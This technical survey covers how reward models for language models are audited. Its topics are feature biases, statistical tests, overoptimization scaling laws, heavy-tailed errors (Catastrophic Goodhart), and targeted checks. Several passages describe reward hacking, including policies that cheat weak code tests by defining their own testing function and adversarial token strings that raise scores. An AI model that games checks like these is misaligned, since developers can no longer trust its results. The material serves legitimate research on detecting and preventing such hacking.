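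The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, and people in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The largest effect was for lists, which the reward models preferred about 90% of the time, but this was harmless because people did too. The reward models were slightly less susceptible to flattery than people. Chatbots used as judges were much more susceptible, picking the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it in about half the pairs.

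Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Part of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs. The edits also change more than the feature they are labelled with. In the paper's example of lengthening, a plain sentence about exercise gains phrases like "muscular fortification" and advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day, so the two versions differ in jargon and detail as well as length.

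The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. The slight preference for jargon may have reflected other qualities of those answers. When the researchers isolated the features, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

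Bharadwaj and colleagues propose using the same kind of edit to correct the reward model. They take training pairs in which neither answer has the feature, add it to the rejected answer, and train the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. With 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. The changes for length, lists and flattery were all within the margin of error, and the estimates for lists and flattery were increases in disagreement.

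School maths problems allow cleaner edits because a program can confirm that an answer is still correct after rewriting. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, first when the correct answer was about 170 words long and then when it was padded to nearly 480. Padding led an older model to pick the correct answer more often, but several newer ones to pick it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

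Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried this hedge, and all five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Such scoring is counterproductive if developers want chatbots to admit doubt.

Their repair needs no retraining. They average the network's internal states over examples with the feature and over examples without it, take the difference as a direction, and remove that direction from the internal state before the network computes the score. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and answer order, but did not work well for flattery or for the bias toward particular language models' style. Removing one bias can also shift optimization pressure onto another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines.

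### Ten disturbances and a paired test

An auditor can also check whether a reward model's preference between two answers stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model's confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability it gives the answer labelled as better. The paper computes this confidence before and after a change to the prompt or the answers, and tests for a drop.

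To see how the test works, suppose that after a change, the confidence on eight pairs drops by 4, 6, 1, 5, −1, 3, 7 and 2 percentage points, an average of 3.4. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. There are 256 ways to assign the signs, and only three give an average at least as high as the observed one, so the p-value is 3/256, or 0.012. With more pairs there are too many patterns to list, so Zang and colleagues draw B of them at random, count the number c that are at least as extreme, and use (c + 1)/(B + 1) as the p-value. Comparing each case with itself removes the variation between easy and hard cases, which would otherwise hide a small drop.

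They tested 26 reward models in ten scenarios. For prompts from ordinary chat, the numbers with a significant drop were:

| Change | Applied to | Reward models affected, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| A random username at the end | Prompt | 12 |
| A random web link at the end | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
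| A longer, more detailed version | Answers | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Answers | 9 |
| Synonyms for key words | Answers | 20 |
| Translation | Answers | 22 |
| Translation with Markdown formatting | Answers | 11 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 reward models failed on both prompts and answers, but their detailed results show that 15 did and another seven failed only on answers. OffsetBias had the largest drop of the 26 for translation, for usernames and for links. The models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety.

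Four reward models had no significant drop on chat: Starling-RM-34B, tulu-2-dpo-13b and two Skywork models built on Gemma 27B. But a reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass all ten scenarios, because its confidence would be 50% before and after any change. An auditor therefore has to read these results together with accuracy.

### A hundred harmless features

An audit that tests many features will find some apparent effects by chance. At a threshold of 5%, testing 100 features that have no effect produces five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.4% if the tests are independent. Zang and colleagues ran 260 tests on chat prompts. If none of the changes had mattered, about 13 tests would have come out significant without correction. Instead, 107 did, so most of those effects must be real, but the total doesn't show which ones are false alarms.

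The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the features that the audit flags. Sort the p-values of L tests from smallest to largest, find the last one for which

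p₍k₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / L

and flag it together with all the smaller ones. Suppose ten tests give 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.04 and five values above 0.2. With no correction the auditor flags five features, with Bonferroni one, and with Benjamini-Hochberg four, since 0.019 is below 0.020 but 0.04 is above 0.025. Zang and colleagues use a version that also divides each threshold by the estimated probability that the change has no effect. This makes it easier to flag a scenario in a group where real effects seem common, such as edits to answers.

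None of these corrections shows whether an effect is big enough to matter. If score differences have a standard deviation of one point, an average effect of 0.02 points across 25,000 pairs is more than three standard errors from zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.02 points raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 50.5%.

Zang and colleagues therefore also require the effect size to exceed a margin that the auditor chooses. Their effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, which measures how consistent the drop is more than how large it is. The eight pairs above have an effect size of 1.26, greater than any in the chat audit, although the loss is only 3.4 percentage points. The test statistic is the effect size times √N, where N is the number of pairs, so for a fixed N, requiring a minimum effect size is the same as requiring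 a minimum test statistic. In their training experiment, they set the margin at the largest effect size that was not significant, so it added nothing to the significance test. An auditor would do better to fix a margin beforehand in percentage points of confidence.

How much an effect matters also depends on how hard the developer optimizes. If bold type adds 0.39 points, the bold version has a 60% chance of winning a single comparison. But the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of one answer over another by exp(difference / β), so with β = 0.1 the odds of the bold version over an otherwise identical plain one become 49 times as high.

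To test whether the measured risk predicts training results, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies against each model, one in ordinary conditions and one with the disturbances added, and had GPT-5 compare the two policies' answers. The disturbed policy won less often when the risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881 between risk and win rate. The change in accuracy under the same disturbances had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rate.

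This is the best evidence so far that conditional queries on a reward model predict what training will do, but the study's design makes it look stronger than it is. The study used five reward models from each end of the scale, so a measure that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the models at random within each group would reach a correlation of about −0.76 on average. The training also used the same chat data and disturbances as the audit. The result shows that the audit predicts which reward models will perform badly under disturbances, but not whether it predicts the quality of a policy trained without them.

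### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of these audits test features that someone suspected beforehand. In newer work, language models propose the features. *UNMASK* (2026) used an automated search for features that predict the label, and rediscovered several known shortcuts in the RewardBench 2 data, including length, headers and apologetic refusals. The search examined only the data, so it shows which shortcuts a reward model could exploit. Testing whether a model does exploit them requires editing the answers.

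He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to name the features that made one of two answers score higher. They tested each explanation by checking that adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score and that removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score. Requiring both results partly guards against side effects, because a rewriter that improves every answer it edits will pass the first test but fail the second. The trained explainers passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Even the best explainer's accounts of the reward model were therefore wrong or unconfirmed more than half the time.

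*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for faults that can be described to a developer in words, whereas other searches look for individual texts that score too high. It studies a Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests features, and a rewriter makes pairs of answers with and without each feature. The search keeps the features that the reward model scores higher but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates as worse, then generates variations on them and repeats the process.

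One line of the search began with a typing error in a sampled answer. Spelling errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points and doubled words lowered it by 0.76, but the next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91. The search settled on triple spaces, which an auditor would probably not have included in a list of features to test.

A search like this tries so many features that some are bound to look good on the data that suggested them. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the promising features on held-out prompts, using three different rewriters and a Bonferroni correction. They then tested the remaining 17 on prompts that the search had never used. Ten passed for both the reward model and the judge, including triple spaces, claims by the chatbot that it learns continuously, and unsourced quotations from officials about events that never happened. In a follow-up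 to the finding about quotations, adding plausible invented details to answers about fictitious events raised the score by 2.5 points, enough for a 93% chance of winning.

The effects depended on the kind of prompt. Putting an answer in list form changed the score by 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts and by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides, so an audit that averaged over all prompts would have missed the effect on how-to requests.

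The judge is a weaker part of the design, since a feature counts as a bias partly because another language model rates it unfavorably. The researchers removed candidate features that they didn't think people would find undesirable, but some of the ten are still debatable. One is suggesting a mental health professional to a user who is distressed by their belief in a conspiracy theory.

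## What a reward model does with extreme scores

Most of the answers an auditor samples or edits have ordinary scores. Optimization selects the answers with the highest scores, which are rare in the human comparisons. A reward model with small errors on typical answers and enormous errors on a few strange ones can pass every check described so far and still ruin a policy trained on it. How bad the outcome can get depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rarer.

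In a light tail, the probability of a value above t falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−λt). If it falls as e^(−t), for example, raising t by one point divides the probability by about 2.7. In a heavy tail, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential. If it falls as t^−2, doubling t divides the probability by only four, however large t is.

### The best of 1,000 answers

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality V plus an error X, and the two are independent standard normal variables. A policy draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a variance of 2, and the highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a high score is real. With normal variables of mean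 zero,

E[V | score = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Here the ratio is one half, so the chosen answer has an expected quality of about 2.3. On average, half of the chosen answer's score advantage comes from error, but its expected quality still rises with n, reaching 3.4 for the best of a million answers.

If the error is not normal but exceeds t with probability t^−2 for any t above 1, the largest error among 1,000 answers is typically close to 40, while the highest quality is only about 3. The answer with the largest error therefore nearly always gets the highest score, and its quality is almost that of an answer picked at random. For a large winning score u, the expected quality is about 3/u, because the error's density, proportional to (u − v)^−3, changes little over the range of plausible qualities v. Averaged over the possible winning scores, the expected quality is 0.08 for the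 highest-scoring of 1,000 answers and 0.003 for the highest-scoring of a million, so drawing a million answers instead of 1,000 makes the chosen one worse on average.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimized against an imperfect score. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

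The true reward rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gains fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at d = a/b.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula. If an answer's score is higher than a fraction F of the reference policy's scores, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × F^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

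KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to that point, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall in true reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on true reward as stopping the training early. The penalty didn't increase the true reward available at a given KL distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

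Independent normal error cannot explain the fall, because under the formula above true quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, discussed below, shows that heavy-tailed error could also produce a fall.

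The problem also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true reward.

More data raises the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a ceiling for normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain is at most roughly

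σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normal draws lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Allowing more than about log M nats therefore gains nothing and exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors. Taken literally, the formula implies that 500 times as much data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the ceiling by about 40%.

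The measured peaks were consistent with this. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact form.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers use the KL penalty to limit the harm from errors in the reward, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when those errors have a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

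Suppose the reference policy gives an answer scoring above t with probability p. A new policy raises that probability to ε and keeps the relative probabilities of answers the same on either side of t. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

ε × log(ε/p) + (1 − ε) × log((1 − ε)/(1 − p))

When ε is small and p is much smaller still, the second term is only about −ε, so the KL divergence is roughly ε × log(ε/p). The average score rises by at least about ε × t.

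If the tail probability p is t^−2, then t = 10^6 gives p = 10^−12. With ε = 0.001, the KL divergence is 0.001 × log(10^9), or about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. The average score still rises by at least 1,000. Further into the tail, with t = 10^9 and ε = 10^−6, the score rises by at least as much with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats.

An exponential tail prevents this. If a score above t has probability e^(−t), then log(ε/p) is t + log ε, and the same rise of 1,000 requires about 1,000 nats, which is more than any penalty of ordinary strength would allow.

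The same small KL divergence also limits how much true quality can change. If quality is normally distributed under the reference policy, a policy within 0.02 nats of it can raise average quality by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and one within 0.00003 nats by less than 0.01. The score can therefore grow without limit while average quality barely changes. This part of the proof doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

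Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the error X is light-tailed and independent of quality V, optimizing for V + X improves quality just as much as optimizing for V alone. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V.

It matters greatly whether the error is independent of quality. In one of the paper's examples, quality is standard normal and the error is zero, except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The score is unbiased at every level of quality and has no heavy tail, but the highest scores nearly all come from mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, the average for all answers. It should be 1, because answers at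 the top of the mediocre range need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. With either value, quality stops rising as scores become extreme.

The theorem shows that disastrous policies with a small KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is likely to find one when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target and the errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, a policy that already hacks the reward can gain more reward by making its hacks more extreme than by improving its other answers.

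### Measuring a tail

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous.

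One of their tools was the Hill estimator. If a variable exceeds t with probability proportional to t^−a, the logarithm of its ratio to a high cutoff averages 1/a among the values above the cutoff. The estimator therefore sorts the values from largest to smallest, uses the (K+1)-th as the cutoff, and computes

H = (1/K) × Σ log(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍K+1₎)

over the K largest. Suppose the six highest scores are 40, 20, 14, 12, 11 and 10. With K = 5, H is 0.54, which implies a tail of about t^−1.9. With K = 2, it is 0.70, which implies t^−1.4. Analysts therefore plot H against K and look for a range where it settles. In a heavy tail it should, but for Starling's scores on the Llama texts it did not.

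Adding 10 to every Bradley-Terry score changes none of the reward model's predictions, but in the example with K = 5 it lowers H from 0.54 to 0.33, so the estimated tail becomes t^−3. An auditor has to choose which constant to add before the estimate means anything, and no choice is obviously right.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens. The best string they found scored only 2.2, and Llama 7B-chat would produce it with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points and incur 13.4 nats of KL divergence. Picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers would incur the same divergence. This is good evidence against a string that would let a policy exploit Starling with little KL divergence, though the search covered a tiny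 part of more than 10^2000 possible strings.

The result also depends on where the answers come from. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model with token sequences that didn't have to make sense, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. An auditor who measured the tail only on the reference policy's answers would have missed the heavier tail.

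These methods measure the tail of the score, while the theorem concerns the tail of the error. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, because quality would otherwise have to cancel out the extreme errors. But a light-tailed error can still do harm if it depends on quality, as in the example of the mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

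### When reference samples stop being informative

In principle, an auditor can predict what an optimized policy will do before anyone trains it, using only samples from the reference policy. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, so the auditor can weight each sampled answer by that factor and compute weighted averages. Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 answers per prompt. The method fails if a few answers carry nearly all the weight, because the average then depends on which rare answers were sampled.

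Bayesian statisticians use a diagnostic called Pareto k to check whether extreme weights make a weighted average unreliable, for instance when they reweight posterior draws in leave-one-out checking. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard family for values above a cutoff, to the largest weights. In the tail, the probability that a weight exceeds t is proportional to t^(−1/k), where k is the distribution's shape parameter. The weights have a finite variance only if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean only if k is below 1. By a common rule of thumb, an estimated k above 0.7 is a warning that the weighted average is unreliable.

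The following link between k and the KL penalty is an original derivation, not a published result. Let the scores for a prompt have an exponential tail with rate λ, so that P(r > s) = e^(−λs), and let w = exp(r/β) be the weight. Then

P(w > t) = P(r > β log t) = e^(−λβ log t) = t^(−λβ)

so k = 1/(λβ). A light-tailed score can therefore produce heavy-tailed weights, and a weaker penalty makes them heavier. With λ = 1, k is 0.5 for β = 2 and 0.8 for β = 1.25. When β is 1 or less, the weights have no finite mean. Real scores have a maximum, so an optimum still exists, but it may consist mostly of answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

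The same assumptions show how much a sample misses. Under the optimized policy the scores have an exponential tail with the lower rate λ − 1/β, which is λ(1 − k). The highest of n reference scores is around (log n)/λ. The share of the optimized policy's answers that score higher than anything in the sample is therefore about

n^−(1 − k)

With 8,192 samples, this is 1% for k = 0.5 and 16% for k = 0.8. Halving the 16% would take 32 times as many samples.

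An auditor can estimate k directly from scores with the Hill estimator. Applied to the weights, it gives the average amount by which the K highest scores exceed the next highest, divided by β. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the estimate. If the average excess is 0.4 points, k is about 0.4 with β = 1 and about 4 with β = 0.1. To keep k below 0.7 with β = 0.1, high scores would have to become 2.7 times rarer with every additional 0.07 points.

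For normally distributed scores, k eventually goes to zero as the sample grows, but this can take far more samples than anyone has. The optimized policy's average score is s/β standard deviations above the reference average, where s is the scores' standard deviation. The highest of 8,192 normal draws is about 3.8 standard deviations above the reference average, so if β is below s/3.8, the typical optimized answer would score higher than every answer in the sample. No reweighting of 8,192 equally likely answers can represent a policy more than log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, from the reference policy.

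A low k means that the reference sample covers the answers the optimized policy will give, but the reward model may still score them incorrectly, so people still have to judge those answers. When k is high, the auditor needs answers from a policy that has been at least partly optimized.

### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are very short, an auditor can score every possible answer instead of estimating the tail. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the same "greatest thing ever" question they used in their later work on inherited value biases. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for Llama-based models and 256,000 for Gemma-based ones, including word and code fragments, emoji and blank spaces.

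The highest-scoring tokens for a small Gemma-based model, at around 4, included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". The lowest, at around −9.5, included words for violent crimes, but also "pathologist" and several words for groups of people. Scores varied more among the good answers than among the bad ones. More common words also tended to score higher, and for many of the models this remained true after the researchers adjusted for how positive the words were.

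The researchers compared the models with people using data from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so they agreed on about 64% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

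The reward models agreed less with people at the extremes. Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, τ was 0.19, and among the 100 lowest it was 0.08, barely better than chance. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it considerably higher. The models ranked "Black people" 6,591st on average out of about 7,500 items, compared with about 203rd in the human ranking. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output may have taught the models to give low scores to any mention of certain groups.

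The human ranking comes from site visitors who don't represent the public, and some items had only six comparisons, so noise probably explains part of the weak agreement. Low scores also matter less for best-of-n than when a developer relies on them to steer a policy away from harmful answers.

A Gemma vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, too many to score. For longer answers, the researchers searched with a token-swapping algorithm like the one Kwa and colleagues used. Many of the high-scoring sequences were ungrammatical and full of emoji. This search shows that such answers exist but, unlike exhaustive scoring, can't establish that nothing scores higher.

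### Penalties and selection rules for heavy tails

If heavy tails defeat the KL penalty, developers could use a different one. Zhang and colleagues propose the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × log Σ π(y)^α × π_ref(y)^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to answers that the new policy has made much more likely. In the earlier example, a policy that raised the probability of an extreme answer from p = 10^−12 to ε = 0.001 had a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With α = 2, the divergence is about log(ε²/p), or 13.8 nats. Moving further into the tail no longer lowers it, since t = 10^9 and ε = 10^−6 also give 13.8 nats.

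Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit bounds the rise in average score when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to a scaling of t, for some positive θ. This condition covers heavy tails with θ below 1, but not power laws such as t^−2. They also show that under best-of-n the score rises by at most the order of (log n)^(1/θ), and conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. Their conclusion holds for the score, but true quality still falls back to the average as n grows when errors are independent and heavy-tailed.

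In their main experiment, the researchers made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The attack on the Skywork model, judged by a separate reward model, gave a similar contrast. Some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one, because the researchers gave every penalty the same weight and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence at these orders.

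Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, change how the policy picks from a set of candidate answers. One existing rule picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), and a more cautious rule uses a weight that rises only linearly with r. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential rule favours a score of 1 over a score of 0.5 by 148 to 1. A linear weight of 1 + r/β favours it by less than 2 to 1. Best-of-Tails chooses a rule between these extremes for each prompt, using a Hill estimate of how the candidates' scores are distributed near the maximum:

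κ = (1/K) × Σ log((1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎))

Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many candidates score close to a fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term differently. When many candidates score near the maximum, choosing only the very highest score gains little, so the method moves toward the linear rule. It moves toward the exponential rule when good candidates are rare.

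They tested the method on school and competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of best-of-n typically rose and then fell. The linear rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the linear rule. Estimates of κ differed widely between prompts, which is a good reason not to describe a reward model's tail with one number.

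The method bases its estimate on the √N highest of N scores, so with 16 candidates it uses four. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. The estimate also depends on where the maximum lies, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural maximum.

### Where to spend expensive checks

Careful human judgment or thorough testing can catch errors that a tail estimate can't, but usually only a fraction of the answers can be checked this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose that fraction during training in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. Their policies wrote code or solved number puzzles and earned a reward for passing a weak test, which they could cheat. In one setting, the policy could define its own testing function, which the grader then ran. A stronger test caught the cheating, but the researchers limited its use.

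The training method, GRPO, draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average, measured in standard deviations. An answer that passes gets more reinforcement when fewer others pass. If k of K answers pass and the rest fail with equal rewards, each passing answer has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

With 16 answers, this is 3.75 when only one passes, 0.97 when eight pass, and 0.25 when 15 pass. An undetected cheat therefore does the most damage in a group with few passes, so Li and colleagues checked those groups first.

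The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat, and the trainer catches them all and gives them the same reward as a failure, then every answer has the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead gave a caught cheat a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing. This puts the cheat as far below a failure as it was above it before, which exactly reverses the update.

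With enough budget to check a third of the passing answers, this method nearly eliminated cheating on programming problems within about ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers checked groups in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of answers were still cheats at the end of training. The targeted method also used about half as many strong checks, because the budget shrank as cheating disappeared. When caught cheats received only the reward for failing, checking the groups with the fewest passes was no better than checking random ones.

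With a 10% budget, cheating persisted in 40% and 45% of answers in two runs, while a 20% budget nearly eliminated it. The experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, started when cheating was already common, and lasted only 40 steps. The strong test was also assumed to be always right, but a policy might learn to exploit any errors the test makes.

These were program tests, not learned reward models, so applying the idea to a reward model is still a proposal. People would judge the answers that training is about to reinforce most, instead of a random sample. With β = 0.5, an answer that scores three points above a typical one gets about 400 times as much weight in the optimal policy, so judging it is a much better use of a rater's time.

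## Simulated futures and rare events in world models

A world model generates sequences of events, so an auditor can run a predictive check on it much as a statistician would. The auditor takes recordings that the developer kept out of training and cuts each one at some moment. The world model receives everything before the cut and the actions the robot took after it, then generates perhaps 100 rollouts. The auditor computes a test quantity for each rollout and for the real continuation.

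Each recording has only one real continuation, so the auditor has to pool evidence from many recordings. For a quantity such as a cup's final position, the auditor computes the share of each recording's rollouts that fall below the real value. This is the probability integral transform again, and a good model gives shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. For events, the auditor can compare the predicted and real counts. Suppose a robot grasps a cup in 500 recordings and the cup is dropped in 4% of the rollouts, so the model predicts 20 drops. If the robot really dropped the cup 35 times, the excess is more than three standard errors.

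Published tests of video models tend to generate only a few videos per scene, which is too few to show whether the predicted futures vary as much as real ones do.

### Choosing what to measure

The difference in pixels between a predicted and a real video is easy to compute but a poor test quantity. If the real video shows a cup falling, a blurred prediction in which the cup vanishes can be closer to it, pixel for pixel, than a sharp one in which the cup lands slightly to one side. Quantities with a physical meaning are more useful. *WorldModelBench* (2025) uses five yes-or-no questions, including whether objects keep their shape and whether they pass through each other. For simulated car crashes, *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) measures momentum and energy and checks whether each car remains recognizably the same. An auditor with a particular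 use in mind would add quantities relevant to that use, such as how often vehicles collide or a robot drops what it is holding.

An auditor can test some physical laws without knowing the scale of the video. A ball thrown at 45 degrees over level ground rises to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed or the strength of gravity. The auditor can measure both lengths in pixels and check the ratio.

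### Why one-step accuracy misleads

Developers often train a world model to predict one step ahead and report its one-step error. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a serious error, a 100-step rollout has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing at least one.

Real errors are not independent, and the physics of the scene can shrink them or magnify them. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error of size ε. After T steps the total is

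ε × (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

With L = 0.9, as with a walking robot that recovers from small stumbles, the total never exceeds 10ε. With L = 1.05, as with a stack of blocks starting to topple, the total reaches about 2,600ε after 100 steps.

An average over steps also hides where the errors occur. A robot might take 100 steps to pick up a cup and first touch it in one of them. A world model that predicted the other 99 steps perfectly but always got the contact wrong would be 99% accurate, yet all its rollouts would be useless.

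This is why the ANYmal simulator that was worse over a single step could be better over a long rollout. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for video, that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long horizon mattered more than short-term realism. They chained 324,000 generated segments into episodes of 20 to 30 segments, and people graded whether each episode ended the way the real robot's attempt had. If each segment had a 95% chance of keeping the episode on course, only 28% of 25-segment episodes would stay on course to the end.

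### Tests of physical accuracy

The best-known physics test for video models is Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filmed 66 experiments twice each from three angles, including one with a rubber duck in the way of a row of dominoes. Each model received the beginning of a video and generated the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real footage in where, when and how much things move, and in pixel values. A second real take would score 100, so the scale allows for ordinary variation between identical experiments. The best of eight models scored 29.5.

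OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0 on physics, although its videos looked the most realistic. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro compared real and Sora videos of the same scene and identified the generated one 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation across the eight models, but eight models are too few to rule one out. Sora also lost points for cutting between camera angles, which is unrelated to physics.

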